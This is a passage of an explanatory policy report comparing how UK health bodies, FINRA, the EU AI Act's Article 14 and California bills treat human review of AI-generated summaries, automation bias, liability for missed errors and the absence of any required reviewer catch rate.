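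British authorities also classify summarizing software differently from the FDA. According to Atiku, NHS England considers that software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarize probably is. NHS Scotland expects summarizing products to be at least Class I devices, and often Class II, a higher risk class. A company could therefore sell the same kind of tool as ordinary software in the United States and as a medical device in Britain. Clinicians in Britain must still check each note, even when the tool is a medical device.

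### FINRA's advice to brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, includes a section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*. In a survey of FINRA's member firms, the most common use of generative AI was "Summarization and Information Extraction".

FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing, apply to AI-written summaries because the rules are meant to be neutral about technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. If a firm uses AI within that system, for example to summarize advisers' emails for a compliance officer, FINRA says the firm's procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

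The more specific advice is optional too. Firms "may want to consider" these steps:

- keeping logs of prompts and outputs
- recording which version of the model they used and when
- having people review the model's outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias

This advice is far more detailed than the monitoring advice in the 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). But it still doesn't specify how many summaries a firm should check, who should check them or how many errors would be too many.

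Logs could help a firm measure how well its reviewers correct errors. Suppose an adviser at a brokerage firm uses an AI tool to draft notes of a client meeting. If the firm keeps the recording, the draft and the adviser's final version, a second person can count the errors in the draft and see how many the adviser corrected. They couldn't see those corrections in a log that contains only the model's output.

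FINRA regulates only its member firms, so an analyst at a non-member investment fund can use AI summaries of earnings calls without following FINRA's advice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules that makes awareness of automation bias part of a legal duty. It requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The system must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

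Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained to evaluate AI output did worse with flawed advice than with unaltered advice in the trial in Pakistan. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override the system, but this helps only after they have noticed an error. It prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately.

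The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
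| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many summary tools will remain outside Article 14 even then. A clinical tool will generally fall under it only if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Summarizing earnings for an analyst is not on the list of high-risk uses, but summarizing a loan applicant's finances and assessing their creditworthiness could be. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These may clarify which summary tools Article 14 covers.

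### Who answers for a missed error

Supporters of relying on human review argue that it keeps responsibility clear. The Medical Board of California holds physicians to the same standard of care whether or not they use AI. New Zealand's medical council tells doctors they can't transfer their professional registration to an AI system. If a wrong dose in a summary harms a patient, a regulator can investigate the licensed person who approved the summary.

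A general duty also has practical advantages. It still applies when a supplier changes its software, and it lets a doctor who treated the patient check less than one who did not. Reviewers who know they must answer for mistakes may also be more careful, although a bonus for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance in Google DeepMind's experiment.

Critics reply that making reviewers responsible does not help them see errors. Atiku argues that if review is rushed or poorly supported, the draft label mainly concentrates blame on the clinician, after the supplier and the hospital have already made the tool part of normal work. AB 1979's author concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a biased model.

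A second California bill, AB 2575, addressed who is to blame when a faulty AI tool contributes to a patient's harm. If a hospital deploys such a tool and a nurse fails to override it, the hospital or the developer might argue in court that the nurse's failure breaks the link between the tool and the harm. The bill would have barred this defence, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575*. State law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

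The union National Nurses United urged the governor to sign both bills, arguing that nurses catch errors every day and that companies want machines to overrule them. The California Hospital Association, in its *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, objected to another part of AB 2575, which would have prevented hospitals from taking action against workers who overrode a tool, even when a patient was harmed. The governor vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Defendants can therefore still try to blame the person who did not override the tool, though a court may reject the argument.

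The usual standard of care may not settle the matter either, because it compares a physician with other reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. If most of them would have missed the same error, as happened with each faulty draft in the patient-message simulation, a patient may struggle to prove that the reviewer was negligent. A court could decide that normal practice is too lax, but it could also find that nobody who reviewed the text did anything wrong. The patient would then have no remedy, even though the rules clearly assign responsibility.

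Mukundan and colleagues propose a stricter approach for AI output that affects people's rights or opportunities. An institution would have to prepare a "Validity Case" stating the claim the institution relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. The same principle could apply to human reviewers. A hospital that calls its summaries safe because doctors check them would need evidence that those doctors find the errors.

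Critics have the stronger case on safety. Naming a reviewer helps decide who must answer for a mistake, but a signature is poor evidence that the summary is correct. A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a summary and also test whether its doctors can do the required review under their working conditions.

### No required level of performance

None of these rules requires a hospital, firm or developer to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, or sets a minimum. Some come closer than others:

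| Rule or guidance | Closest it comes to measuring review |
|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Developers "may need" to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation |
| AB 3030 | Nothing beyond the condition that a provider has read and reviewed the message |
| AI-scribe guidance | Some documents require monitoring, but without consistent error measures or limits |
| FINRA's report | Suggested human review of outputs and regular checks for errors |
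| Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret and override the output |

Developers could use the FDA's usability testing to measure performance by planting errors and counting how many of them users found. But the guidance does not specify this, and a developer could instead ask users whether the tool was easy to use, as the click-to-inspect study did.

FINRA's suggested checks would mainly measure the model. If a firm finds errors in 2% of its AI drafts, it still doesn't know whether advisers correct most of those errors or send them to clients.

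A minimum catch rate would be hard to write into law. A reviewer might find 90% of wrong numbers but only half of the omissions, and a developer could raise the score by choosing easy errors for the test. Regulators would need a test that uses summaries with several kinds of known errors, sets realistic time limits, and changes often enough that nobody could learn the answers. They could begin by requiring hospitals and firms to run such a test and publish the results, without setting a pass mark.
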